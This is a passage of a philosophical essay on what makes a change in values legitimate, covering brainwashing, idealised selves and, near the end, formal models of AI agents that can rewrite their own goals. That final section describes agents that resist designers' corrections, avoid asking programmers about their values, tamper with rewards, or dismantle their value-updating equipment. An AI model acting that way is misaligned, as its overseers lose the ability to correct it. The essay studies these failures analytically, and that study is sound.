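Callard answers that people often grasp part of a value and act in order to grasp the rest. Someone learning to appreciate classical music may pinch herself to stay awake through a symphony, or arrange to meet a friend at the concert so that she can't back out. A music lover wouldn't need to do either. These acts make sense only as steps towards becoming a music lover, so the standard for judging them comes from the self she is trying to become.

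Deferring to the later self is a weak test for brainwashing, because brainwashing can also produce that self's approval. Effort doesn't rule out brainwashing either, since an eager recruit to Elsa's cult could also pinch herself to stay awake through a four-hour drum solo. Callard's description of how others help an aspirant is more useful. A learner relies on her teachers less and less, like a child learning to balance a bicycle without a parent's support, while a successful cult may take over more and more of a member's day. Elsa's mother could notice whether Elsa was becoming more or less dependent without having any opinion about jazz.

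Aspirants also have a reason to keep checking whether they want the new value. Callard thinks they can't be sure until they have it. A group that forbids newcomers to wonder whether they want what it offers is asking for a certainty they can't yet have.

### What she would think if she knew

Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, asks how a person would react to learning where her values came from. He imagines a revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured, and who discovers that this experience is the only reason she is devoted to the cause. If knowing this would alienate her from her devotion, she isn't autonomous in acting on it. Christman means that she would feel the devotion constrained her like an outside force, and would want to reject it and resist its effects.

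A person doesn't have to approve of the process that shaped her. A man may think his parents were too strict without feeling alienated from the character his upbringing gave him. He can also have mixed feelings about that character, since Christman doesn't require him to embrace it wholeheartedly.

Elsa might seem to pass too easily, since she may laugh when told about the drugs and say it was a funny way to discover Miles Davis. Christman guards against this by requiring that nothing has manipulated her reflection to give a particular answer. His examples are drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation, and schooling that severely limits the chance to raise questions. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes a later version in which the reflection must also be sustained and cover a variety of conditions. Elsa should therefore reflect more than once and in different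 circumstances, such as when she is sober and when she is at her mother's house.

If she still loves jazz after that, she can keep it. This seems right, since she can say that the cult wronged her and still think the music is wonderful. But the case shows that Christman's test is better for deciding whether she should now treat the value as her own than for deciding whether the cult's method was acceptable.

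An earlier version of the test concerns the person's attitude while her values are changing. *History and Personal Autonomy*, by Mele, quotes this version, which depends on whether she resisted the development of a desire when attending to that process, or would have resisted if she had attended to it. Elsa's change fails if she would have walked out of her second meeting on seeing what was in the tea. Brainwashing is less likely to pass this version, because it relies less on values that the process produced. But a ten-year-old whose parents make her practise the violin may also fail it by resisting with full attention, then grow up devoted to music and have no complaint.

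Quante objects that "alienation" is ambiguous. The test is too strict for ordinary people if even mild alienation counts against a value. If only deep alienation counts, the test excludes only people so divided that they can barely present a settled self, and a woman who is uneasy about how she came to her faith, but not enough to fight it, would pass. Quante prefers what he calls a default-and-challenge structure, in which we presume that a person is autonomous until we have a reason to doubt it. This suits these cases well, because nobody needs to investigate Daniel, while the tea is a good reason to investigate Elsa.

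Christman himself discusses reasons to distrust reflection. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to his estranged wife. Because of his Christian upbringing, he reflects on his feelings for Sue and mistakes them for a friend's concern. An observer who relied on Jude's reflections would conclude that his love was not really his own. Reflection can also damage what it examines. If a woman tells her husband that she has been reconsidering their marriage, he may be shaken even if she has decided to stay.

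### The same values overnight

Mele is also known for comparing two people with the same values, one who acquired them gradually and one who had them implanted overnight. In a case of this kind, Ines has become devoted to her pupils over twenty years of teaching. Paul, who teaches at the same school, did as little as he could until somebody altered his brain one night without asking him. He woke up as devoted as Ines, with the same supporting habits and convictions, and is delighted with himself.

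Paul and Ines now have the same attitudes, so if only Paul's change is objectionable, the reason must lie in their pasts. On Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter where a desire came from, so his view gives no basis for distinguishing the two cases.

Paul's change is disturbing because it bypassed his own ability to judge and influence what he cares about. Its speed isn't the problem. People sometimes come to care about something in a single evening, and the change would seem much less disturbing if Paul had tried for years to care about his pupils and then asked for the operation.

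Frankfurt's defender can reply that somebody wronged the old Paul, but that the new Paul's values are as much his own as anyone's. This is plausible, especially after he has stayed late to help his pupils every week for ten years. But it doesn't give the old Paul the safeguard he would have wanted. An agent choosing safeguards has to reason from the old Paul's position, since the change hasn't happened yet.

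### Would it have worked for anything?

Carlsmith considers another sign of brainwashing, which can be checked without asking the person anything. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its message, its success is suspect. For example, an orator who could have talked the same crowd into the opposite view hasn't given anyone a reason to believe him. Elsa's cult could probably have used the same methods to make her love something else, such as bagpipes.

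This content test rules out some acceptable changes. Most people grow attached to their home town and would have grown attached to another if they had been born there, yet few would call that brainwashing. The test also allows some changes it should rule out. The novel that creates egoists would pass if it worked only because of what it says, so that a novel in praise of altruism would have no comparable effect.

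The usual reason for the test is that a method that can persuade people of anything is a poor guide to the truth. That reason also doesn't apply here, because Carlsmith is considering a view on which there is no independent truth about what to value. Someone who holds that view needs a different reason for objecting to the orator.

One repair is to ask whether the same method would have worked with something worthless. Daniel might have come to love bossa nova through the same weeks of listening, but probably not a car alarm, whereas the cult could have made someone love even that. This test matches the earlier question of whether the process would have ended if it had failed to deliver. It still doesn't clear some attachments that people regard as innocent, such as the love children often have for parents who treat them badly. It also requires someone to judge what is worthless, which is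 much harder for religions than for car alarms.

### Four cases

The tests are easier to compare on the same four examples. Tom's parents brought him up to value hard work and thrift. Charlie, the depressed man who once refused a cure, agrees to try an ordinary antidepressant, and after two months he cares about his garden again. Elsa is in her cult. Ingrid has a child after thinking about it for a year, knowing that it will change what she cares about and can't be undone. All four are now happy with their values.

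| Test | Tom's upbringing | Charlie's antidepressant | Elsa's cult | Ingrid's child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later approval | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Ammann: self-determination and course correction | Fails in early childhood, may pass later | Passes if he chose it freely and can stop | Fails | She chose it freely but can't reverse it |
| Callard: acting on a partial grasp of the value | Hardly applies to a small child | Doesn't apply, since he wants a cure and not a new value | Fails, unless she came looking for what jazz offers | Passes if she has some sense of what is good about being a parent |
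| Christman: no alienation on learning the history | Passes, unless his schooling stopped him asking questions | Probably passes | Depends on what she thinks once she is sober and away from the cult | Passes |
| Mele's comparison: did the change bypass the person's judgment? | Partly, before he had much judgment to bypass | Yes, but with his consent | Yes | Partly, since love for a baby doesn't wait for reasons |
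| Content: would it have worked for any values? | To a large extent | Probably not | Yes | To some extent, since she would probably have loved a different child |

Later approval is the only test that gives the same result in all four cases, so it can't distinguish an acceptable change from brainwashing here. The other tests give mostly the same result for Elsa, but anyone who applied them strictly would have to condemn much of ordinary life.

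Helen is a less clear case than Elsa, because she could easily have stopped her first visits to the community but could hardly have left by the time of the vow. The community had also taken over more of her life each year, which a good teacher would not do. If she learned that somebody had deliberately kept her short of sleep, she might disown her faith, or she might say that God works in odd ways. The tests suggest that the gift and the vow were much more doubtful than the visits. For someone designing a safeguard for her, that distinction would be more useful than a single verdict on the whole ten years, which the tests don't give.

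### Parents and pills

In the dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, Ammann grants that strong versions of her criterion would make most parenting illegitimate. She counts this against those versions, because a sensible criterion has to allow some realistic way of raising children. She also observes that no agent is completely separate from its surroundings, so influence alone can't make a change in values illegitimate.

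Under a weaker version, one might judge an upbringing by whether the child becomes better able to steer his own development as he gets older. It makes little sense to demand that a two-year-old determine his own development, because he has few settled values to guide him. If Tom's parents answered him when he asked why thrift mattered, he could work out at eighteen whether he agreed. If they punished him for asking, he may be just as thrifty but not know how to question it.

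Some parents will object that the weaker version favours families who encourage questions over families who teach obedience. They are right, and a defender of that version should admit it, but she can reply that it leaves Tom free to choose obedience later, whereas an upbringing that forbids questions leaves him less free to reject it.

A reader of Ammann's argument suggests that a change is illegitimate if something directly alters a person's brain, but then notes that antidepressants do this too. Consent matters, but it can't be the whole answer, because a patient may agree to take a pill without knowing what it will do to him, and Gandhi consents to every pill in the thought experiment.

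A better reply is that some drugs that bypass a person's reasoning leave them better able to reason afterwards, and Gandhi's pills do not. Depression can make it hard to concentrate or to imagine anything going well. Suppose that after two months Charlie can finish a book again, and can consider evidence that his life will improve as well as evidence that it won't. He can then better judge almost anything, including the pill. His doctor can check this improvement without relying on his gratitude.

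The distinction is harder to draw if the drug helps Charlie think more clearly but also stops him minding an injustice he spent years campaigning against. He could come off the drug for a while to see whether the old concern returns, but his depression might return too and impair his judgment. His doctor might do better to try a different drug and see whether Charlie's mood can improve without the indifference.

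### Bridges with no stopping place

Some good changes can't be stopped halfway. Another reader of Ammann compares them to a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle risks injury. If a person wants to cross, and would still want to after learning more, it seems odd to object that she can't turn back. Having a child, as in Ingrid's case, is a change of this kind.

Ammann acknowledges that her criterion will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good. For example, it would normally rule out pressing a button that made everybody in the world peaceful. She thinks this is acceptable because giving up on legitimacy could lead to much worse. Her argument is persuasive for a button that changes billions of people who were never asked, but less so for Ingrid, who is changing mainly herself and has thought about it for a year.

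In a case like hers, the chance to correct course could come before she does something she can't undo. She can talk to parents who regret having children and parents who don't, look after her sister's children for a fortnight, and change her mind at any time in that year. She needs more of these chances beforehand the less she can undo afterwards.

A cult could use the same argument. Its leader may say that nobody can understand the faith until they have taken a permanent vow, and that doubters should think hard and then take it. One answer is to ask why the step is irreversible. Nobody made parenthood permanent to keep Ingrid in it, but Helen's community could have accepted one-year vows and gained from requiring a permanent one. If the people who made a step irreversible benefit when nobody can leave, their claim that it has to be irreversible deserves little trust.

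### A fair process that ends badly

Suppose a man who takes no drugs reads widely about ethics and argues with people who disagree with him, and could stop whenever he likes. After five years he concludes that the suffering of weak people doesn't matter. He passes every test that Elsa fails. Nobody manipulated him, and reviewing the history of his view wouldn't alienate him from it, since he remembers all of that history.

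When someone's values change in a way that troubles his friends, something may have gone wrong along the way, and they should look for a bad argument or a fact he ignored. But if they insist that there must have been a flaw simply because of where he ended up, they are no longer judging the process that changed his values.

Ammann resists judging a change by the values it leads to, because she thinks there is ultimately no neutral standpoint for judging them. She looks instead to political philosophy and the philosophy of science, which study processes that correct errors largely regardless of where people start. She concedes that in practice people may have to consider the resulting values too, though she finds this unsatisfying in theory.

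The concession matters more than she suggests. For some purposes, it is enough to call the man's change legitimate and his new values terrible, just as one can accept an election result and oppose the government. His neighbours can protect themselves from him without pretending that somebody brainwashed him. But when he was still deciding whether to begin his five years of reading, it would have been little comfort to learn that a fair process would make him cruel.

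He could also limit which values he ends up with, by asking his brother to intervene if he ever starts to defend cruelty, however good his reasons sound. Any such limit would protect bad values as well as good ones, so he should probably keep the list of forbidden values short.

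## Can an idealised self supply the standard?

The brother of the man who came to defend cruelty may think that the man still hasn't thought hard enough, and that he would change his mind if he really understood what weak people go through. The brother is appealing to an idealised self, which suggests a general standard. A change in a person's values is acceptable if she would approve of it with full information and after unhurried reflection.

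By this standard, both the earlier and the later self can be wrong. The Russian may have been naive at twenty-five and complacent at fifty, and his wife doesn't have to choose between the two selves if she can work out what he would think without either fault.

### The view behind the proposal

Carlsmith defines idealising subjectivism as the view that something is valuable for its own sake, relative to a person, if and only if she would want it, endorse it or have a similar attitude towards it after idealisation. Her idealised attitudes must also be what makes it valuable. Without that condition, a believer in objective value could accept the rest of the definition, on the grounds that well-informed people are better at noticing what is already valuable.

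Desires often seem to improve with better information, but in two examples from *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995), the information corrects a mistaken belief. Someone who learns that a glass holds poison no longer wants to drink from it, but wanted something safe to drink all along. Someone who wants to see a man hanged no longer does on learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused.

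Carlsmith gives harder examples. Betty is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realised that she only wanted to impress a friend. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano but would give the money to a charity that saves lives if he imagined those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. To idealise these people, one has to decide which of their conflicting attitudes should take priority. Carlsmith suspects that some of the view's appeal comes from cases like the glass of poison, which don't require such a decision.

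The philosopher Peter Railton, who defends a view of this kind, asks what the idealised self would want the actual self to want. This avoids the silly result that a woman lost in Naples should not want a map because a fully informed version of her would know the way to her hotel. The informed version would want her actual self to have one.

On this view, an idealised self need not be kind. Carlsmith accepts that a perfectly coherent agent could want as much suffering as possible without making any mistake by its own values. If the man would still defend cruelty after ideal reflection, his brother can protect people from him but can't claim that he has misunderstood his own values.

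The proposal also leaves open which self to idealise. Given full information and plenty of time, Helen the young reporter might conclude that independence matters most to her, while the devout Helen might conclude that prayer does. Unless both would eventually reach the same view, somebody has to choose between two idealised Helens, which is no easier than choosing between the actual ones.

### Why idealise at all?

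In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why we should idealise a person's values if there is no independent truth for her to get right. When there is such a truth, ideal conditions matter. For example, it makes sense to ask the time of someone who has an accurate watch and can see it clearly, because the time doesn't depend on what they think it is. But if a person's attitudes are what make things valuable, it is unclear why her present attitudes aren't enough. Critics suspect that idealisers choose their conditions to get the answers they already believed in.

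Norlin (1995) compares the view with a standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. The comparison makes idealising seem less suspicious, since it is normal for a painter to take a canvas to the window to judge its colours. But people mostly agree that daylight is better than candlelight for judging a colour, whereas Helen's old editor and the head of her community would not agree on whether to judge a life of prayer after a month of silence or a month in a newsroom.

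A subjectivist can reply that people's desires concern things as they really are. In an example of Carlsmith's, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. This is a good reason to include information in the idealisation, and it doesn't assume any independent truth about value. It is a much weaker reason to include calm, empathy or a vivid imagination, which idealisers often add. They still have to explain, for example, why a person should decide when calm rather than agitated. David Sobel has defended subjectivists against Enoch, whose reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, repeats the complaint that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely let all of those responses count.

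### Fixing the procedure from outside

Carlsmith considers whether anyone could specify the right procedure without referring to the agent's own attitudes. Full information is the best candidate because, if there are no independent truths about value, someone who has it has nothing left to learn. But subjectivists usually hold that facts alone can't settle what to care about for its own sake, and this is as true of all the facts together as it is of a few. Helen might know everything about the community and her own psychology and still have to decide how much independence she would give up for peace of mind.

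The order in which a person learns things may also affect where she ends up. In the computer model built by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, an agent describes each case by its answers to some yes-or-no questions. Its rule consists of a standard example and a limit on how far other cases may differ from that example. Their method can be applied to the woman with the half-brother. Suppose she asks four questions about anybody who might have a claim on her loyalty:

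- Are they related to her by blood?
- Did they grow up with her?
- Are they decent?
- Are they in debt?

Her standard example is her full brother, who is related to her, grew up with her, is decent and has no debts. She thinks she owes loyalty to anyone who differs from him in at most one of these respects.

The woman's adopted sister is decent but in debt. The sister differs from the brother in two respects, so the rule excludes her, but the woman feels certain that she owes her sister loyalty. She decides to change her standard example as little as she can. She could replace her brother with someone just like him but unrelated to her, or someone just like him but in debt. Under either change, the rule would include her sister.

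Then she considers her half-brother, who is related to her, decent and in debt, but didn't grow up with her. She has no feeling about him, so she applies her rule. He differs from the unrelated example in three respects, and on that version she owes him nothing. He differs from the indebted example in only one, and on that version she owes him loyalty. With the same information and the same feelings, she could reach either answer, and the method gives her no reason to prefer one small change to the other.

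If she had considered her half-brother first, her original rule would have excluded him, because he differs from her full brother in two respects. Agents in the model can't reopen a decided case, so when she came to her sister, she could only have switched to the unrelated example. The indebted one would have included her half-brother. She might therefore have helped him, but only if she had considered her sister before him.

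Real people can reopen cases, which might remove this effect. Baumgaertner and Lassiter left out reopening because they wanted every agent to reach an equilibrium, and people who can reopen any case may never reach one.

More detailed procedures also tend to include value judgements. One common suggestion is to imagine many copies of a person who argue, bargain and vote on what to value, but somebody has to choose the voting rule. Similarly, a person seeking reflective equilibrium has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. In science, simplicity can count in favour of a theory because simple theories often turn out to be true, but Carlsmith asks why it should count in favour of a set of values if there is no truth for those values to match.

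### A self too distant to trust

Full information is also far more than a human brain can hold. To illustrate this, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self shows him its ideal world, where light bounces in complicated patterns between tiny mirror-like machines. It can't explain to him what is good about this world, though it says the result is a bit like happiness and compares it with abstract jazz. On whether any of it is conscious, it thinks the closest short answer is no.

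Carlsmith then supposes that he can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but the enlarged self tells him solemnly that choosing them would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

A person would agree with his idealised self if he went through the process that produced it, but that alone doesn't show that he should agree now. The idealised self may have found something precious that he is too limited to see, or it may have become as foreign to him as a machine that wants only paperclips. Carlsmith points out that someone deciding whether to have a dog put down would hardly ask what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy.

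The more an idealisation adds to a person, the fewer factual mistakes her idealised self will make. But she will also be less able to follow how its values developed from hers, so she has less reason to see its wishes as a correction of her own. Smaller differences are easier to follow. For example, if a friend who has read one more book than she has disagrees with her, she can ask what was in the book.

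Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a related objection to the theory that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. One of its examples is the choice between a religious life and a secular one, where what the person comes to value depends on which she chooses. According to Norlin's review, the paper has two main arguments.

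One objection to using an idealised self as the standard is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman keeps pointing out her friends' faults. Her idealised self needs empathy to understand fully how this feels to them. If the actual woman has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive self wants for her. Norlin gives the example of somebody who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him loves it.

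Rosati also argues that the ideal adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathy and one of stubborn insensitivity changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream. One probably has to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Helen's adviser would have to feel the full force of faith and of doubt, and then rank them without being a believer or a sceptic. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine.

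The requirement that a person's good engage her is controversial too. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, quotes Railton's remark that it would be "intolerably alienated" to think that someone's good might fail to engage him even if he were rational and aware. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for such a requirement and concludes that none succeeds.

Hawkins accepts the requirement only for goods that a person already has. In her example, Samia writes for a newspaper but gets no pleasure from writing, is not happy doing it and sees no value in it, so it is hard to believe that writing is good for her now. But a good that a person could have only after changing a great deal doesn't need to attract her beforehand. On this view, the best choice for someone may be one that she doesn't recognise as good.

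If Hawkins is right, the reporter's lack of interest in prayer doesn't show that a life of prayer would be bad for her. The devout Helen's enthusiasm doesn't show that it is good for her either, because Hawkins claims only that a positive response is necessary.

### Letting the actual person choose the conditions

A person could instead pick the procedure herself. Rosati requires something like this. Roughly, the idealising conditions must be ones whose results the actual person would care about when she is in an ordinary good state of mind, free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a modest version of full information, such as knowing everything the person is capable of knowing.

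This gives the idealised self some authority again. The young Helen might say that she would trust what she thought after a year of visits, with money in the bank and after talking to people who had left, but not what she thought after a year of sleeping four hours a night. She doesn't need to understand faith to say this.

But people have conflicting attitudes about procedures as well as about values. Helen may trust silent retreats on the day she comes back from one and distrust them after lunch with her editor. Her attitudes can't determine the procedure until someone decides which of them count, and she has no procedure for deciding that.

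If a person's present attitudes determine how she is idealised, the standard also can't correct those attitudes. A man of twenty who wants the elders of his church to correct him would then have an idealised self that believes whatever they end up teaching him. An outsider might object that he wouldn't choose the elders if he knew more about them, but this approach considers only what he chooses now.

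Idealisers normally side with Harriet's wish to be rid of her cruel desire, even though the desire is just as much hers. Carlsmith also asks why an attitude should win just because it is about another attitude. People don't always defer to such attitudes in practice. Someone who believes in weighing principles against intuitions may find that this method requires her to give up something she loves, and decide that the method must be flawed. Carlsmith thinks a good account should allow for such cases.

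Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts against another of Rosati's complaints. Rosati thinks these accounts can't properly address what kind of person someone should become, because they identify her with the motives she has now. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. The second Helen arrived without faith but hoped to acquire some. Beaulieu's reply helps in her case, because an idealised version of her could keep that hope and not treat her present lack of faith as fixed, but it helps less with someone whose ideals conflict.

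### Letting the idealised self choose

The outsider's objection about the church elders suggests letting the idealised self choose the procedure. This is circular, because nobody can identify the idealised self without already having a procedure. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting method is the one the best voting method would select. A procedure could meet the weaker condition that the person it produces approves of it, but brainwashing can meet that condition too.

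Carlsmith also considers mixing actual and idealised attitudes. A person could start with a procedure she trusts now and have a second process check each step. But the second process has its own steps, which could also be mistaken. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with each step needing approval from another ten copies who have thought about that step for a thousand years. He can't see why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or one more layer of checking.

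The number of copies grows quickly. Suppose each copy takes only ten steps and each step needs ten checkers. Ten copies take a hundred steps, which require a thousand checkers. Those checkers take ten thousand steps, which require a hundred thousand more. The last layer is always unchecked, however many layers there are.

People ordinarily stop checking when more checking isn't worth the effort. An accountant who has checked the figures three times knows she may still have missed something, but there is a correct total and she has probably found it. Idealising subjectivism can't treat its last layer this way, because the output of the procedure is what makes a value correct for the person. If Carlsmith stops at ten copies and a hundred would have disagreed, he has only picked one standard over another, so he can't say that the ten came close to the truth.

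### An attempt to write the standard down

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) tries to state such a standard. He meant it as a goal for a powerful artificial intelligence, based on the wishes of humanity as a whole, but the wording applies just as well to one person. It describes what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It counts these wishes only where they converge, and the extrapolation should follow people's own wishes about how to extrapolate.

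This description combines all the approaches that Carlsmith discusses. Knowing more and thinking faster are improvements specified independently of the person's wishes. Becoming more the person one wished to be depends on one's actual wishes, which may conflict. The clause about how to extrapolate is circular if it refers to extrapolated wishes, and if it refers to actual wishes, nothing corrects them. The description also doesn't specify how much more people should know or in what order they should learn it. It expresses well what many people hope reflection would do for them, but someone using it to test a particular change in her values would still have to make most of the difficult choices herself.

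### If the idealised selves disagree

Yudkowsky's condition about convergence suggests a way to make those choices matter less. Perhaps most careful procedures lead to nearly the same values, whatever a person reads first and however many copies of her do the thinking. If so, Helen's sister could use any of those procedures.

Agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's computer model tend to diverge, even though they don't settle at random. With five yes-or-no questions, an agent could settle in 128 places, not counting the trivial ones of accepting everything or rejecting everything. Two agents who settled at random would agree less than 1 percent of the time. Human beings may converge more because they share a biology and talk to one another, though talking can also lead them to converge on a mistake.

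Some people still argue for betting that careful reflection always leads to the same conclusions. If it does, a person who ignores it misses out, and if it doesn't, she has lost nothing by trying. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that she could lose a great deal. Someone with no firm views about what matters can only gain from a procedure that gives her some, but someone who is sure that cruelty is wrong could lose something she thinks worth fighting for if she hands the question to a procedure that might have reached either answer.

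A more cautious reply is to accept whatever most of the reasonable idealisations agree on. They can settle some cases without settling all of them, just as "bald" clearly applies to some men even though it has no exact boundary. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake for him to devote himself to eating as many bricks as possible, because hardly any plausible idealised version of him would do so. In Helen's case, one idealised self might have spent ten years in prayer and another might have interviewed everybody who ever left the community. They might never agree about faith, but both could think that she shouldn't take a permanent vow just because she has no money and nowhere else to go, since the believer would want her to take it freely.

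This reply still requires a judgement about which idealisations are reasonable. Hypnosis and blows to the head are easy to exclude, but it is harder to decide about a novel that turns its readers into egoists. Going by the majority of idealisations is also awkward, because anyone can invent more variants that favour her side.

Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience and can float anywhere in space and time, but is not much cleverer than he is. It can see how other people live and how his actions affect them. He trusts it partly because it is so ordinary, and would trust it less if it rebuilt itself into something he couldn't understand. A friend was distressed to think that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject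 this self. What a person would become under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

On this view, some choices about values partly create the standard instead of discovering it. That seems true to how people make such choices, but it gives up much of what the proposal was meant to provide. An adviser whom Helen can overrule can't settle the dispute between her earlier and later selves, because each of them will decide how much weight to give the advice. The advice can still change her mind, for example if she learns that she would value obedience only after a long period without sleep.

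### Safeguards that don't need the answer

Keeping several paths of reflection open for someone requires much less knowledge than steering her towards the values of her idealised self, because steering requires identifying those values in advance. Helen's sister can help keep those paths open without knowing whether a life of prayer is worth more than a life of reporting. She only has to recognise some of the things that would stop Helen from continuing to think about it, such as exhaustion, isolation and having no money to leave.

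Suppose that Helen takes two advisers seriously, an idealised believer and an idealised sceptic, and that their scores are on a common scale. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Choice | Score from the believer | Score from the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent vow, savings given away | 10 | −10 |
| One-year vow, savings kept | 7 | −2 |
| Staying away | 0 | 0 |

If she gives the believer a weight of p and the sceptic the rest, the permanent vow is worth 20p − 10 and the one-year vow 9p − 2. The one-year vow is best when p is between about 0.22 and 0.73. Within that range she doesn't have to decide how much weight each adviser deserves, and people who disagree about religion could recommend the same arrangement to her. The permanent vow is better only if she is fairly sure the believer is right.

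The believer's lower score for the one-year vow reflects what is lost by keeping a way out. A safeguard should therefore let Helen commit permanently once she has thought about it enough.

Since the order of reflection can affect the result, it also makes sense to go over important questions more than once, in a different order each time. The woman with the half-brother could write down what she decided about each relative, put the list away and start again with the one she considered last. If she reaches a different answer, she has learned that her first answer depended on where she began, and she should hesitate before she cuts anyone out of her will.

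The man who came to defend cruelty could do the same. He began with books, so his brother might ask him to work in a nursing home for six months before returning to the arguments. He may come back horrified by what he used to think, or he may come back unchanged. If he is unchanged, his brother would still have to oppose him, but could no longer hope that he had only read things in the wrong order.

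## Can acceptable value change be defined for an artificial agent?

The brother can send the man to work in a nursing home without first defining good reflection, because he can see what happens and think again. A programmer has to give an agent an explicit rule for comparing possible futures, and the rule has to specify whose values count, and when. Researchers have proposed several such rules since 2015, and writing them as formulas makes it easier to see what each answer to "endorsed by whom?" implies.

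### Judging the future by present or later goals

Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goals was informal. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved that the conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates its options. Each action in their model can also rewrite the agent's utility function, at no cost. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
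- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it rewrites.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how it will act after rewriting it.

Their example is a chess program that sends its moves as text and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program would normally earn 0.5 a step, but only 0.1 after the change because it would play carelessly. Each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, so a constant 1 adds up to 10.

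| Agent | Value of keeping its goals | Value of changing them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes them |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps them |

For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always gives maximum utility is an optimal plan. An ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal plan makes only changes that keep its behavior optimal by its original goals, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

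The hedonistic rule lets the later self judge the change, so it directly rewards self-ratification. The best possible change is the one that makes the agent approve of everything. The realistic rule lets the earlier self reject the change. This protects the chess program from the bug, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will also resist its designers if they try to correct wrong goals they gave it. If the designers meant it to learn its goals gradually, it will have a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

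The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it covers only changes to the utility function. The chess program could still tamper with the board to receive the reward for winning without having won.

### Compensating an agent for a change of goals

A year earlier, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) looked for an agent that would not interfere when people taught it values. He imagines an agent with equal confidence in two views, one that values cakes and one that values deaths. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmers which view is right.

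Suppose the agent judges its later actions by its present, divided values. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake, worth 0.5, or killing three people, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people. It doesn't ask, because 1.5 is more than 1.

One repair is to judge later actions by the values the agent will have by then, but this can fail when the agent can predict the programmers' answer. Asking is now worth 1 if the answer is "cake" and 3 if it is "death", an average of 2, so the agent asks. But if it predicts that the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would instead go to great lengths to get the answer "cake".

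Armstrong's solution requires that the agent can never predict which way its values will shift. Whatever the agent does, its present confidence in each value must equal the average confidence it expects to have later, and this must also hold given any fact it might learn. An agent that is sure its programmers will say "cake" therefore has to value cake already, and gains nothing by staying silent.

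This resembles the principle about foreseeable preferences that Harman rejects, but it is more plausible here because the agent treats its programmers' answer as evidence about which values are correct. Helen could follow the same rule only if she already regarded the community as an authority on how to live. Otherwise, predicting that she would come to value obedience would give her no reason to value it now. Armstrong also says it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

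He therefore offers a cruder method, which makes the agent indifferent to a change of goals. When it receives a signal to switch from utility function u to utility function v, its score becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change doesn't happen)

E means the expected amount, and I have left out a constant for earlier changes.

If the agent expects 8 from u by keeping its goals and 12 from v by changing them, its score after the change is v − 12 + 8, so it expects 8 either way. If it expected only 3 from v, its score would be v − 3 + 8, and it would again expect 8. It gains nothing by blocking the change or by bringing it about. Adding a constant doesn't affect which actions are best by v, so after the change the agent pursues v fully. Armstrong also sends the signal through a random event that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent can then calculate what it would have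 expected without the change, and nobody has to give it false beliefs.

An indifferent agent still has no reason to maintain the equipment that updates its values, and might dismantle it for parts or build other agents that lack it. It will also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. For example, an agent that makes paperclips today and will make staples tomorrow would use up all the staple wire to produce one more paperclip.

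The method also doesn't identify which changes are acceptable. Armstrong wants the agent to be indifferent only to changes that its program recognises, and to resist all others. But somebody has to choose those changes, and if they included a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder, an indifferent Gandhi would take it. Indifference stops the agent from obstructing a change by making the decision independent of the agent's approval, which leaves it to whoever sends the signal.

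### When a system changes the person it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a system that can change what its user wants. Their model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind
- A, the actions open to the system
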